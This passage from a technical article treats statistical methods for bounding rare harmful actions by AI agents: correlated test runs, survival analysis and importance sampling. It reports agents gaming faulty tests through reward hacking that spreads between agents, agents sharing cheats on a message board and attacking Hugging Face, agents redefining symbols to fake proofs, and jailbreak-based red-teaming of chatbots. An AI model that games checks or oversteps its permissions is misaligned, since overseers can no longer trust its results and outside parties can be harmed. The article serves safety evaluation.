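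In a reply, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini largely agree. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they objected that they had never proposed the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses that others attributed to them. The level of reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheap computing had already made much larger tests possible. With larger tests, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a result counts as a failure. For AI agents, the corresponding doubts are about the test environment, as with Anthropic's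 misconfigured network, and the monitors that read transcripts.

Another reply is that no one needs confidence in a system's whole lifetime on the day it enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million flights, whereas testing before certification might cover a thousand. Regulators initially need only enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. Operation in those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a release to a conservative estimate of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead.

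Releasing an agent in stages limits how many severe events follow the first, provided that someone notices the first and stops the release, but it doesn't make a severe event less likely. With Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 20,000 clean runs support a first stage of about 1,050 runs with a 95% chance of no event. Each clean stage allows the next to be about 5% larger. Reaching a million runs takes about 77 stages, and the chance that all of them are clean is still 2%.

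The aircraft argument also assumes some chance that the software has no faults at all, which would easily explain a long clean record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that assumption for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning. The assumption is no more justified for agents built on language models.

### A bound for conversations

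Ordinary sampling works much better when failures are common. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* to bound the chance that a chatbot gives dangerous help somewhere in a conversation. Their method, C3LLM, starts with 68 harmful requests from a public collection (28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime). For each request, they generated 100 related but milder questions and linked the ones with similar meanings.

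A conversation is then a random route through these questions, which they drew in four ways:

- picking questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a "jailbreak", text meant to defeat a model's safeguards
- following links from one question to the next
- following links to an end point close to the harmful request
- moving closer to the request when the model answers and backing away when it refuses

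They drew 50 conversations for each request and each method, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

With jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1's median interval for the cybercrime requests was 72% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1% to 10.6% on chemical and biological requests under all four methods, but the adaptive method gave 20% to 47% on cybercrime, so a developer who tested only one subject would have misjudged the model. All the models are now old, but the comparison with simpler tests is still useful. In 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime request and method, DeepSeek-R1's lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate from single questions.

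Even a perfect score in this design shows little about how rare failures are. Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0 to 7.1% in two of the cybercrime conditions, which is the interval for 50 conversations without a failure. Fifty conversations are enough to tell a model that fails half the time from one that seldom fails, but not to tell a failure rate of one in 100 from one in a million.

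The statistical guarantee also applies only to conversations drawn by these four methods. It is sound for those conversations because Wang and colleagues drew each one independently from a distribution they had defined. A campaign that repeatedly runs the same few hundred scenarios does not sample this way.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

In the example campaign, each of the 400 scenarios ran 50 times. Runs of the same scenario share a task, an environment and any trap hidden in it, so if one run goes wrong, another is more likely to go wrong too. The *intra-scenario correlation*, ρ, measures how similar their outcomes are on a scale from 0, where runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, to 1, where all runs of a scenario have the same outcome.

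The number of events in *m* independent runs has variance *mp*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds a term for every pair of runs, which brings the variance to *mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give about the same information.

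With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 20,000 runs then give about as much information as 3,400 independent ones, and the bound on severe events rises from 1.5 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Upper bound per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 13,400 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 3,400 | 8.8 |
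| 0.5 | 25.5 | 780 | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 75 |

When events are rare because a small share of scenarios is dangerous and the rest are perfectly safe, ρ is almost exactly the event rate within the dangerous scenarios. If ρ is 0.1, the agent misbehaves in one out of ten runs of a dangerous scenario and never in a safe one, and the exact bound for the campaign is 7.5 in 10,000. If the danger is spread more smoothly across scenarios, following a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is 4.3 in 10,000. The design effect is therefore somewhat pessimistic here, but ignoring the correlation would be a much bigger mistake.

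A campaign with no events gives no information about ρ, because when every run has the same outcome, nobody can see whether events would have fallen in the same scenarios. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reports that, as a result, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow to near certainty. One explanation is that perfectly correlated tests would also produce an unbroken string of successes, but a few scattered failures rule out perfect correlation.

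The tester therefore has to estimate ρ from other data, most obviously the milder violations. One rough method is to calculate, for each run with a violation, the share of the other runs of that scenario that also had one, and then average these shares. If the campaign's 15 violations fell in three scenarios with five each, that share would be 4 out of 49 for every run with a violation, so ρ would be about 0.08 and the bound on severe events about 7.5 in 10,000. If they fell in 15 different scenarios, the estimate of ρ would be zero. Severe events may cluster more tightly than mild ones, so it makes sense to report the bound for a larger ρ as well.

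Counting scenarios instead of runs avoids the problem. None of the 400 scenarios had a severe event in any of its 50 runs. If the tester drew them independently from real tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400, or about 0.75%, on the share of tasks that would produce an event within 50 runs. This bound holds for any ρ. It also applies to the rate per run, since a task's chance of an event in a single run can't exceed its chance in 50, and this gives the 75 in 10,000 in the last row of the table. The campaign can therefore support a bound between 1.5 and 75 in 10,000, depending on what the tester assumes about clustering, and the tester should state that assumption beside the bound.

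Anthropic's incidents show that clustering is a practical concern. Treating the six affected runs found in July among 141,006 as independent gives an upper bound of about one in 12,000. But the six runs came from only three scenarios, one of which produced four of them. Treating them as three incidents of two runs each roughly corrects for this and raises the bound to about one in 9,000. Accounting for the uneven split would raise it further. The July account gives the total number of runs but not the number of distinct scenarios, so readers cannot calculate a scenario-level bound.

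Littlewood and Strigini had described the same mechanism in backup systems. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than engineers had hoped, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. The engineers had hoped the failures would be independent, so that two programs that each failed once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million. A scenario with a hidden trap is also a difficult input, and running it again with a different random seed doesn't test a new input.

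### When to buy new scenarios instead of repeats

With 400 scenarios and ρ = 0.1, doubling the repeats to 100 per scenario lowers the bound only from 8.8 to 8.2 in 10,000, while doubling the scenarios to 800 adds the same number of runs and lowers it to 4.4. The effective sample size can never exceed 400/ρ, or 4,000, however many times the tester repeats the original 400 scenarios. If the original 20,000 runs had covered 4,000 scenarios with five runs each, the bound would have been 2.1 in 10,000.

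New scenarios cost more than repeats, because someone has to build and check them. If a new scenario costs as much as *c* runs, the number of repeats that gives the largest effective sample for the money is

*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If setting up a scenario takes as many resources as 20 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about 13 when ρ = 0.1 and about 140 when ρ = 0.001. Repeats are therefore a good use of the budget when even the dangerous scenarios rarely produce an event, but a poor one when they tend to produce one quickly. Repeats are also necessary after a scenario has produced suspicious behavior, since a single run can't show how often it happens.

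The new scenarios have to differ in substance. Four hundred scenarios made by changing names and file paths in 20 templates may provide closer to 20 scenarios' worth of evidence, and finding no harmful actions in 20 only bounds the share of dangerous templates at about 14%. Shared test software creates the same problem on a larger scale. In Anthropic's case, a single misunderstanding about internet access led to incidents in several scenarios.

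### Agents that see one another's work

The runs discussed so far have been separate, even when they shared a scenario. But developers increasingly run agents in teams that share files and messages, so one agent's behaviour can change another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

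Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In the team conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

The model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To isolate the cause, Vaid also planted the records himself. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them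 still cheated.

He then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the previous code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating therefore clusters both because it spreads between agents and because it depends on the scenario, and a test with only one problem could have found either widespread cheating or none.

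In such a system, a bound should treat each group of agents that can influence one another as a single unit. Even a correlation of 0.1 within a network of 256 agents would mean that they provide only about as much information as 10 independent runs. If all 12 networks had been clean, a cautious tester could have concluded only that at most 22% of such networks would contain a cheat. Separate runs that write to a common memory also form one group, because an early run can influence all the later ones. A tester who wants a bound for a single agent should therefore wipe shared files between runs. A bound for a team requires running many separate teams.

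How far the result extends to real deployments is uncertain. Most of the experiments used one model and began with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good technique, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Counting these as 34 violations would badly overstate the evidence about how often an agent discovers such a trick, because the discovery happened only once.

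The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about a different case, in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may reflect which agents went there. Vaid avoided this problem in his planted-record experiments by choosing what each agent saw.

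## Analysing when in a run failures occur

Survival analysis measures how the risk changes over a run. The rule of three cannot show this because it gives a 40-step run the same weight as a 2,000-step run, though it is fine for an overall event rate.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

The *hazard* at step *u*, written *h*(*u*), is the probability that a run has its first event at that step, given that it reached the step without one. The *survival function* *S*(*t*) is the probability of getting through the first *t* steps with no event. A run can only do that by getting through each step in turn, so

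*S*(*t*) = ∏<sub>*u*=1…*t*</sub> (1 − *h*(*u*))

and the risk of an event by step *t* is 1 − *S*(*t*). If the hazard is one in a million for the first 1,000 steps and ten in a million for the next 1,000, the risk over the whole run is about 1.1%, nearly all of it in the second half. (The hazards here are per step, so 1,000 steps at one in a million add only 0.1%.)

A run that ends before any harmful action occurs is censored, meaning the tester knows only that it was clean up to its last step. Leaving out censored runs would overstate the risk, and counting them as clean for all 2,000 steps would understate it. Survival methods count each run in the denominator only up to the step where it ends.

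Ignoring censoring can cause large errors. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured how long memory software for agents took to retire a stored shortcut that was no longer worth using. With one type of rule, 28% to 69% of these shortcuts were still in use when the test ended, depending on the model. Estimated delays that accounted for censoring were seven to eight times longer than a simple average, which counted the remaining shortcuts as retired when the test ended.

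Dropping a censored run is harmless only if the runs that leave at a given step were about as risky as those that continue. A step limit fixed in advance and a random server crash both satisfy this condition, but a monitor that stops suspicious runs does not.

The tester also needs a step number for every event. *DreamGuard* (2026) dates a harmful run at the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if carried out, which is similar to the rule for attempts in the example campaign. When reviewers could not settle on a step, the study kept the run in its totals but left it out of the timing results. Leaving out a few runs is reasonable, but if reviewers could not date three of 15 violations, every hazard estimate would be about a fifth too low on average.

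A harmful action often doesn't end the run. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office-type work, 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs also completed their task. A log of how each run ended would therefore record most of these unsafe runs as successes. In an analysis of first events, a run leaves the at-risk group at its first event, even if it continues for another thousand steps.

### A life table for the example campaign

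A life table divides the run into intervals and estimates the risk in each. The table below does this for the campaign's 15 milder violations.

| Steps | Runs at risk at the start | First violations | Risk in the interval | Average hazard per million steps | Risk since step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 20,000 | 3 | 0.015% | 0.6 | 0.015% |
| 251–500 | 9,000 | 2 | 0.022% | 0.9 | 0.037% |
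| 501–1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.10% | 2.0 | 0.14% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.50% | 5.0 | 0.64% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each interval without a failure: 0.99985 × 0.99978 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.9936. A run that goes the full 2,000 steps therefore has an estimated failure risk of about 0.64%. The crude rate, 15 failures in 20,000 runs, is 0.075%, less than an eighth of that, because most of those runs ended long before the last interval, where most of the risk lies.

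The table counts the runs at risk only at the start of each interval, but 11,000 of the 20,000 runs ended within the first 250 steps and so were at risk for only part of that interval. A common correction subtracts half of the runs that leave during an interval from the number at risk. Applying it to the first three intervals raises the full-length risk to 0.70%, assuming that all 1,200 long runs reached the step limit. If they instead dropped out steadily over the last 1,000 steps, the estimate would be about 1.2%. A tester should therefore report how many runs reached the limit as well as how many passed step 1,000.

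The *Kaplan–Meier* estimator avoids the problem by recalculating survival at every step where an event occurs. If a violation happens at step 1,500, when 700 runs are still going, the estimated survival is multiplied by 699/700. The estimator requires the exact step of each event and of each run's end, which most agent logs contain.

The usual standard error for a survival estimate comes from Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies to agents:

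SE = *S*(*t*) √(∑ *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)))

Here *d* is the number of events in an interval and *n* is the number of runs at risk. For the campaign, Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of 0.21 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of about 0.98%. This bound is too low, because the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for the last interval alone is also 0.98%, and the overall bound must also cover the risk in the first 1,000 steps. The Greenwood bound assumes normally distributed errors, and six events are too few for that assumption. Calculating the interval on the log(−log *S*) scale and converting back gives a more plausible upper bound of 1.1%.

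The campaign recorded no severe events. The 1,200 long runs therefore gave an upper bound of 0.25% on the risk of a severe event after step 1,000, compared with 0.015% for the first 250 steps. The 0.25% bound also applies to the whole run, because the worst case consistent with the data puts all of the risk in the last interval, which the fewest runs reached.

Either of two assumptions about timing would lower the 0.25% bound, which requires neither. The campaign covered about 7.75 million steps after the half-interval correction. With no severe events in those steps, the upper bound on the risk in a full-length run would be 0.08% if the hazard were the same at every step. It would be 0.14% if severe events followed the same time pattern as the milder violations. But the milder violations became more frequent in later steps, so a constant hazard looks doubtful, and nothing in the data shows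 that severe events share their pattern.

Lowering the late bound from 0.25% to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean runs that go past step 1,000. Only 6% of the campaign's runs get that far, so the developer would need 500,000 runs in total, unless it chose tasks that take longer. The 0.25% bound also assumes that the long runs went to the end. If only 300 of them were still going at step 1,900, the bound for the last 100 steps would be 1%.

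### When finishing the task competes with failing

An agent that has finished its task can no longer cause harm in that run. Finishing is therefore a *competing event*, meaning one that prevents the event being studied. The life table treated completed runs as censored, so its 0.64% is the estimated risk for a run that lasts 2,000 steps, not the share of runs that will go wrong, because most runs finish sooner.

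That share is the *cumulative incidence*. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives the formula for agents:

*F*(*t*) = ∑<sub>*u*=1…*t*</sub> *e*(*u*) ∏<sub>*j*=1…*u*−1</sub> (1 − *a*(*j*))

Here *e*(*u*) is the hazard of the harmful event at step *u*, and *a*(*j*) is the total probability that the run ends at step *j*, harmfully or not. The product is the chance that the run is still going. In the campaign, 100%, 45%, 20% and 6% of runs were still going at the start of the four intervals. Multiplying these shares by the interval risks gives 0.015% + 0.010% + 0.020% + 0.030% = 0.075%. This equals the crude rate, as it should when the tester has followed every run until it finished or reached the limit. If crashes had cut some runs short, the crude rate would be too low. The Aalen–Johansen estimator handles this by treating crashes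 as censoring and completions as competing events.

A developer forecasting the total harm from a deployment needs the cumulative incidence, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is more useful to a customer who plans to give the agent only very long jobs. The developer can also use the life table to adjust the forecast for a different mix of run lengths. If 80%, 65% and 50% of deployed runs reached steps 251, 501 and 1,001, and the interval risks stayed the same, the cumulative incidence would be 0.35%, so a million runs would contain about 3,500 milder violations instead of 750.

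Comparing agents by cumulative incidence alone can be misleading. An agent that finishes tasks quickly has less time to go wrong, so it may look safer than a slower agent with the same hazard at every step. Finishing sooner does reduce total harm, but this advantage disappears on tasks that neither agent can finish.

With constant hazards and no step limit, the chance that a run eventually ends in harm is the hazard of a harmful ending divided by the sum of the hazards of all endings. If the task is impossible, the run can't end in completion, so only giving up or outside intervention can keep that chance below 100%. The early Opus 4.6 faced this situation when a fault stopped it from quitting. Bouke also cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one set of these tasks fell from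 54% to 9%. The option may also have changed how readily the model tried to cheat, so earlier endings may not account for the whole drop.

Leaving out the possibility that a run finishes without a violation can lead to alarming conclusions. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, modelled 357 short agent runs as movements between five risk levels and concluded that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. Their model guarantees this conclusion because a violation is the only ending it allows. In their data, however, only 4% of system administration runs and 3% of debugging runs contained a violation, and the rest ended without one.

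Few published evaluations contain enough detail for this kind of analysis. Bouke audited 102 of them and found that 79 did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed, so a reader cannot tell which runs were still at risk at the end. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and none released everything needed to estimate all the hazards.

### Impossible tasks and misleading censoring

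The Kaplan–Meier estimate for late steps assumes that runs which finished early would have behaved like the remaining ones if they had continued. Hard tasks can break this assumption because they make runs longer and may also give the agent a reason to take a harmful action.

In OpenAI's experiments with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, agents used an unsanctioned message board to share ways of cheating, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that the models appear to have cheated because they believed some tasks were impossible.

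Bouke used OpenAI's figures to estimate the size of the effect. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This ratio doesn't show how much the hazard differed at a given step, because it is calculated per task and agents on never-solved tasks had more time to find the board.

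The same confusion could explain the whole pattern in the example campaign. Suppose the 1,200 long runs all had impossible tasks, all 15 violations happened in those runs, and the hazard in them was constant throughout. (Runs continue after a violation, so an early violation can occur in a long run.) We would then expect 1.9, 1.9, 3.8 and 7.5 violations in the four intervals, close to the observed 3, 2, 4 and 6. The hazard in the life table would rise only because runs with solvable tasks end sooner, leaving a larger share of runs with impossible tasks.

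In that case, no run would have a risk of 0.64%. The risk would be 15/1,200, or 1.25%, for a run on an impossible task and zero for a run on a solvable one. The life table understates the risk on impossible tasks because it divides their early violations by the number of runs in a mostly harmless group.

A tester can check this by looking at how long the runs with early violations lasted. If most of the nine runs with violations before step 1,000 became long runs, that supports the explanation above, but if they finished quickly, time itself is a better explanation. The tester can also classify scenarios as solvable or impossible before the campaign and make a life table for each group, to compare runs at the same step. With 15 events the separate tables will be imprecise, but they are easier to interpret than a pooled table that mixes two effects.

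### Testing whether the hazard rises

The simplest test splits the run at a step chosen in advance and assumes a constant hazard on each side. If the hazard is the same on both sides, the expected share of violations after step 1,000 equals the share of observed steps after it. At most 1.2 million of the campaign's 7.75 million steps came after step 1,000, so a constant hazard predicts about 2.3 of the 15 violations there. The chance of six or more is about 2%. Choosing the most striking split after seeing the data would make a small probability much too easy to obtain.

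The *Weibull* distribution gives a test without a split. Its survival function and hazard are

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)<sup>*k*</sup>] and *h*(*t*) = (*k*/λ)(*t*/λ)<sup>*k*−1</sup>

where λ sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, rises when *k* is above 1 and falls when it is below. Drug-safety analysts use the same curve for the time between a first dose and a reaction. Fitted to the campaign's violations, it gives *k* of about 1.75, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.4. But a Weibull hazard can only rise throughout or fall throughout. If an agent is risky at the start, safe in the middle and risky again at the end, the fitted *k* may be close to 1 and look reassuring.

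A *discrete-time logistic hazard model* can follow such a pattern and include other causes of risk. The tester makes one row of data for each step of each run, up to the first event or the end of the run, and marks whether an event happened at that step. Logistic regression then estimates

ln[*h*(*t*)/(1 − *h*(*t*))] = α<sub>*t*</sub> + β*x*

where α<sub>*t*</sub> describes how the risk changes over the run and *x* is some feature of the run at that step, such as whether the task is impossible or how many steps have passed since the last context compaction. For rare events, *e*<sup>β</sup> is close to the factor by which the feature multiplies the hazard. Rows can also cover whole intervals, but the intervals then need equal lengths or an adjustment. In the campaign, the risk in the last interval is 33 times that in the first, but the last interval is four times as long, so the risk per step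 rises only about eightfold.

With fifteen events, the campaign can estimate one effect, perhaps two, under the common rule of thumb of around ten events per coefficient. Ordinary logistic regression also fails when one group has no events, because the estimated coefficient diverges to minus infinity. Firth's correction prevents this with a small penalty. In the simplest case, it works like adding half an event and half a clean run to each group. For the severe events, it would give a risk of 0.5/1,201, or 0.04%, in the last interval. That estimate comes entirely from the correction and should not replace the 0.25% bound.

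All of these tests treat the violations as independent. If the six late violations came from only two scenarios, the evidence of a rising hazard would be much weaker than a probability of 2% suggests. Resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it too becomes unreliable when only a handful of scenarios contain any violations.

### Two survival studies of language models

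The largest study of this kind, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), adapted the Stanford marshmallow test. It covered 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps across eight models. At each step, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait for two at the end. The event analysed was taking the single marshmallow, which is neither rare nor harmful. The study reports that 17.6% of runs ended this way, but its count of 14,025 such runs is 16.6% of the total. The higher figure matches the average of the rates in the study's 512 experimental cells, with every cell weighted equally.

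The models showed three hazard shapes. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed within the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14, which a Weibull curve could not have represented. The boundaries between these groups are loose, since the paper lists Qwen3 as nearly flat in one place and as an early-peak model in another.

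Prompts also changed the hazard. An agent told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of giving in at a given step as one told to act as an adult. Bogdanov and colleagues had thousands of events, enough to estimate a separate baseline hazard for every step as well as these effects. Censoring was simple because every run had the same 20-step limit and the agent had no task it could finish before then.

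*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied conversations in which a model first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a false claim of expertise. The event was the first wrong answer. The study covered 36,951 turns from nine models, and the event was common. Of the 140 conversations used to test a warning system, 88 failed within eight turns.

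One study compared three types of survival model. In a Cox model, a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. In an accelerated-failure-time model, it stretches or shrinks the time to failure. A random survival forest combines many decision trees. The accelerated-failure-time models predicted the chance of survival much better than the Cox models, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with about 0.34. A large change in wording from one challenge to the next raised the hazard, but the size of this effect varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption of a constant factor. A tester who fits a single hazard ratio to a long agent run should check whether the effect varies over the run.

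Their finding that conversations with more total drift failed less often needs more caution. They interpreted it as models adapting to gradual change, but a conversation can accumulate drift only while it lasts. The Cox analysis partly avoids this problem because it compares conversations at the same turn. Their other models used summaries of whole conversations, and if those summaries stop at the first failure, longer survival would produce more drift, even if drift did nothing to prevent failure. The same problem arises when the total number of commands or files in an agent run is used to predict when it will fail.

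### How mixtures can hide a rising hazard

Impossible tasks can make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Mixing safe and risky scenarios can make a rising hazard look like a falling one. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 equally long runs contain a trap and the rest carry no risk. Among the trap runs still without an event, the risk rises from 50% in the first third to 70% in the second and 90% in the last. Among all runs still without an event, it falls from 1% to about 0.7% and then 0.3%.

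| Part of the run | Trap runs at risk | Events | Risk in trap runs | Risk across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Second third | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.71% |
| Last third | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.27% |

The pooled hazard falls by nearly three quarters even though the hazard in every risky run is rising. As risky runs fail and drop out of the pool, safe runs make up a growing share of those that remain. Demographers call the hidden difference in risk between individuals *frailty*.

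This effect is strong only when a large share of the risky runs fail. If the trap caused an event in one run in 1,000, almost all the trap runs would still be at risk at the end, and the pooled hazard would rise along with theirs. For very rare events, a more likely problem is that the risky tasks are short. Their runs finish early, so the pooled hazard appears to fall for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour over time.

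Pooling types of task can also reverse a comparison between risk levels. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's pooled data, a run at the "mild" risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, while one at the "critical" level had a 30% chance. Within each type of task, the critical level had the higher chance, as expected. The pooled figure for the mild level was high because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where all 100 runs contained a violation. Similarly, the pooled curve in the marshmallow study shows an early peak followed by low risk, which hides a late rise in two of the eight models.

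Separate life tables for each type of scenario are the best remedy when there are enough events. An alternative is a frailty model, which gives each scenario its own unobserved level of risk, but it needs several scenarios with repeated events. If 15 violations were spread over 15 scenarios, the data would contain almost no information for estimating how risk varies between scenarios.

### The constant-hazard hypothesis

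Researchers have debated since 2025 whether hazards change over a task, though the debate concerns failure to complete tasks, not harmful actions. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success would then decline exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

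Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. He also warned in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant hazard, would produce a curve with a declining hazard.

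Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Hamilton had been more cautious, because length and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's tasks. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall than METR's own log-logistic curve, although the two give very different horizons at 99% success.

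Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, confirmed the problem described in Ord's footnote by showing that METR's log-logistic curve cannot determine how an agent's hazard changes during a task. METR's data record whether an agent succeeded on a task of a given length, not when it went wrong. Zhao proved that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or from tasks whose hazards all rise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so its results generally meet this condition.

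Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard changes during a run. Two independent runs of a one-hour task have the same total exposure as one run of a two-hour task. If hazards are constant, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the chance of success on a two-hour task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If hazards rise within a task, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success. In the Weibull case, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed equals *S*(2<sup>1/*k*</sup>*t*), where *S* is the success curve for single runs. Comparing the success curves for paired and single runs gives an estimate of *k*.

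Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. No model showed a clear decline in hazard. In the older release, the 95% interval for *k* was entirely above 1 for all five leading models, which points to a rising hazard. Those intervals came from pairs of runs started at different times, because a shared fault could make runs launched together agree. In the newer release, only five of the ten leading models had enough such pairs, and three of those five had intervals entirely above 1. When Zhao used all pairs but kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten models had an interval entirely above 1.

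The result also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a typical one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, *k* above 1 would reflect their difficulty and would be little evidence that agents get worse as they go. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to separate these two explanations. Nobody has yet clearly refuted the constant hazard, which is a simple baseline, and the evidence that hazards decline is much weaker than it seemed in February 2026.

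Unlike METR's data, the transcripts from a safety campaign show the step at which each violation happened, so the tester can directly compare early and late hazards within the same scenario. But when nearly all the repeated runs are clean, there are too few violations to reveal much about timing.

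## Measuring failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling

The example campaign found no severe events in 20,000 runs, and ruling out a rate above one in 20 million by ordinary sampling would take 60 million clean runs. Some methods need far fewer runs because they make the event more common during the test and correct for the change afterwards. Others estimate the rate of a rare event from the rates of more frequent ones. Nearly all the published experiments with these methods test single replies or short passages of text, and none of those described here measured a harmful action late in a long agent run, so the methods may not reduce the number of runs as much for agents.

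### Importance sampling

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run in a million, and a less safe variant of the same model takes it in one run in ten. A thousand runs of the variant would include about 100 harmful ones. If each of those was 100,000 times as likely with the variant as with the original, the tester counts each as 1/100,000 of a harmful run. The 100 runs then add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of one in a million.

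Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model produces a run *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the variant does. The estimate from *N* runs of the variant is

(1/*N*) ∑<sub>*i*=1…*N*</sub> Φ(*y<sub>i</sub>*) *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>*)/*q*(*y<sub>i</sub>*)

where Φ is 1 for a run with an event and 0 for a run without one. The ratio *p*/*q* is the run's *weight*. The estimate is right on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful run that the original can.

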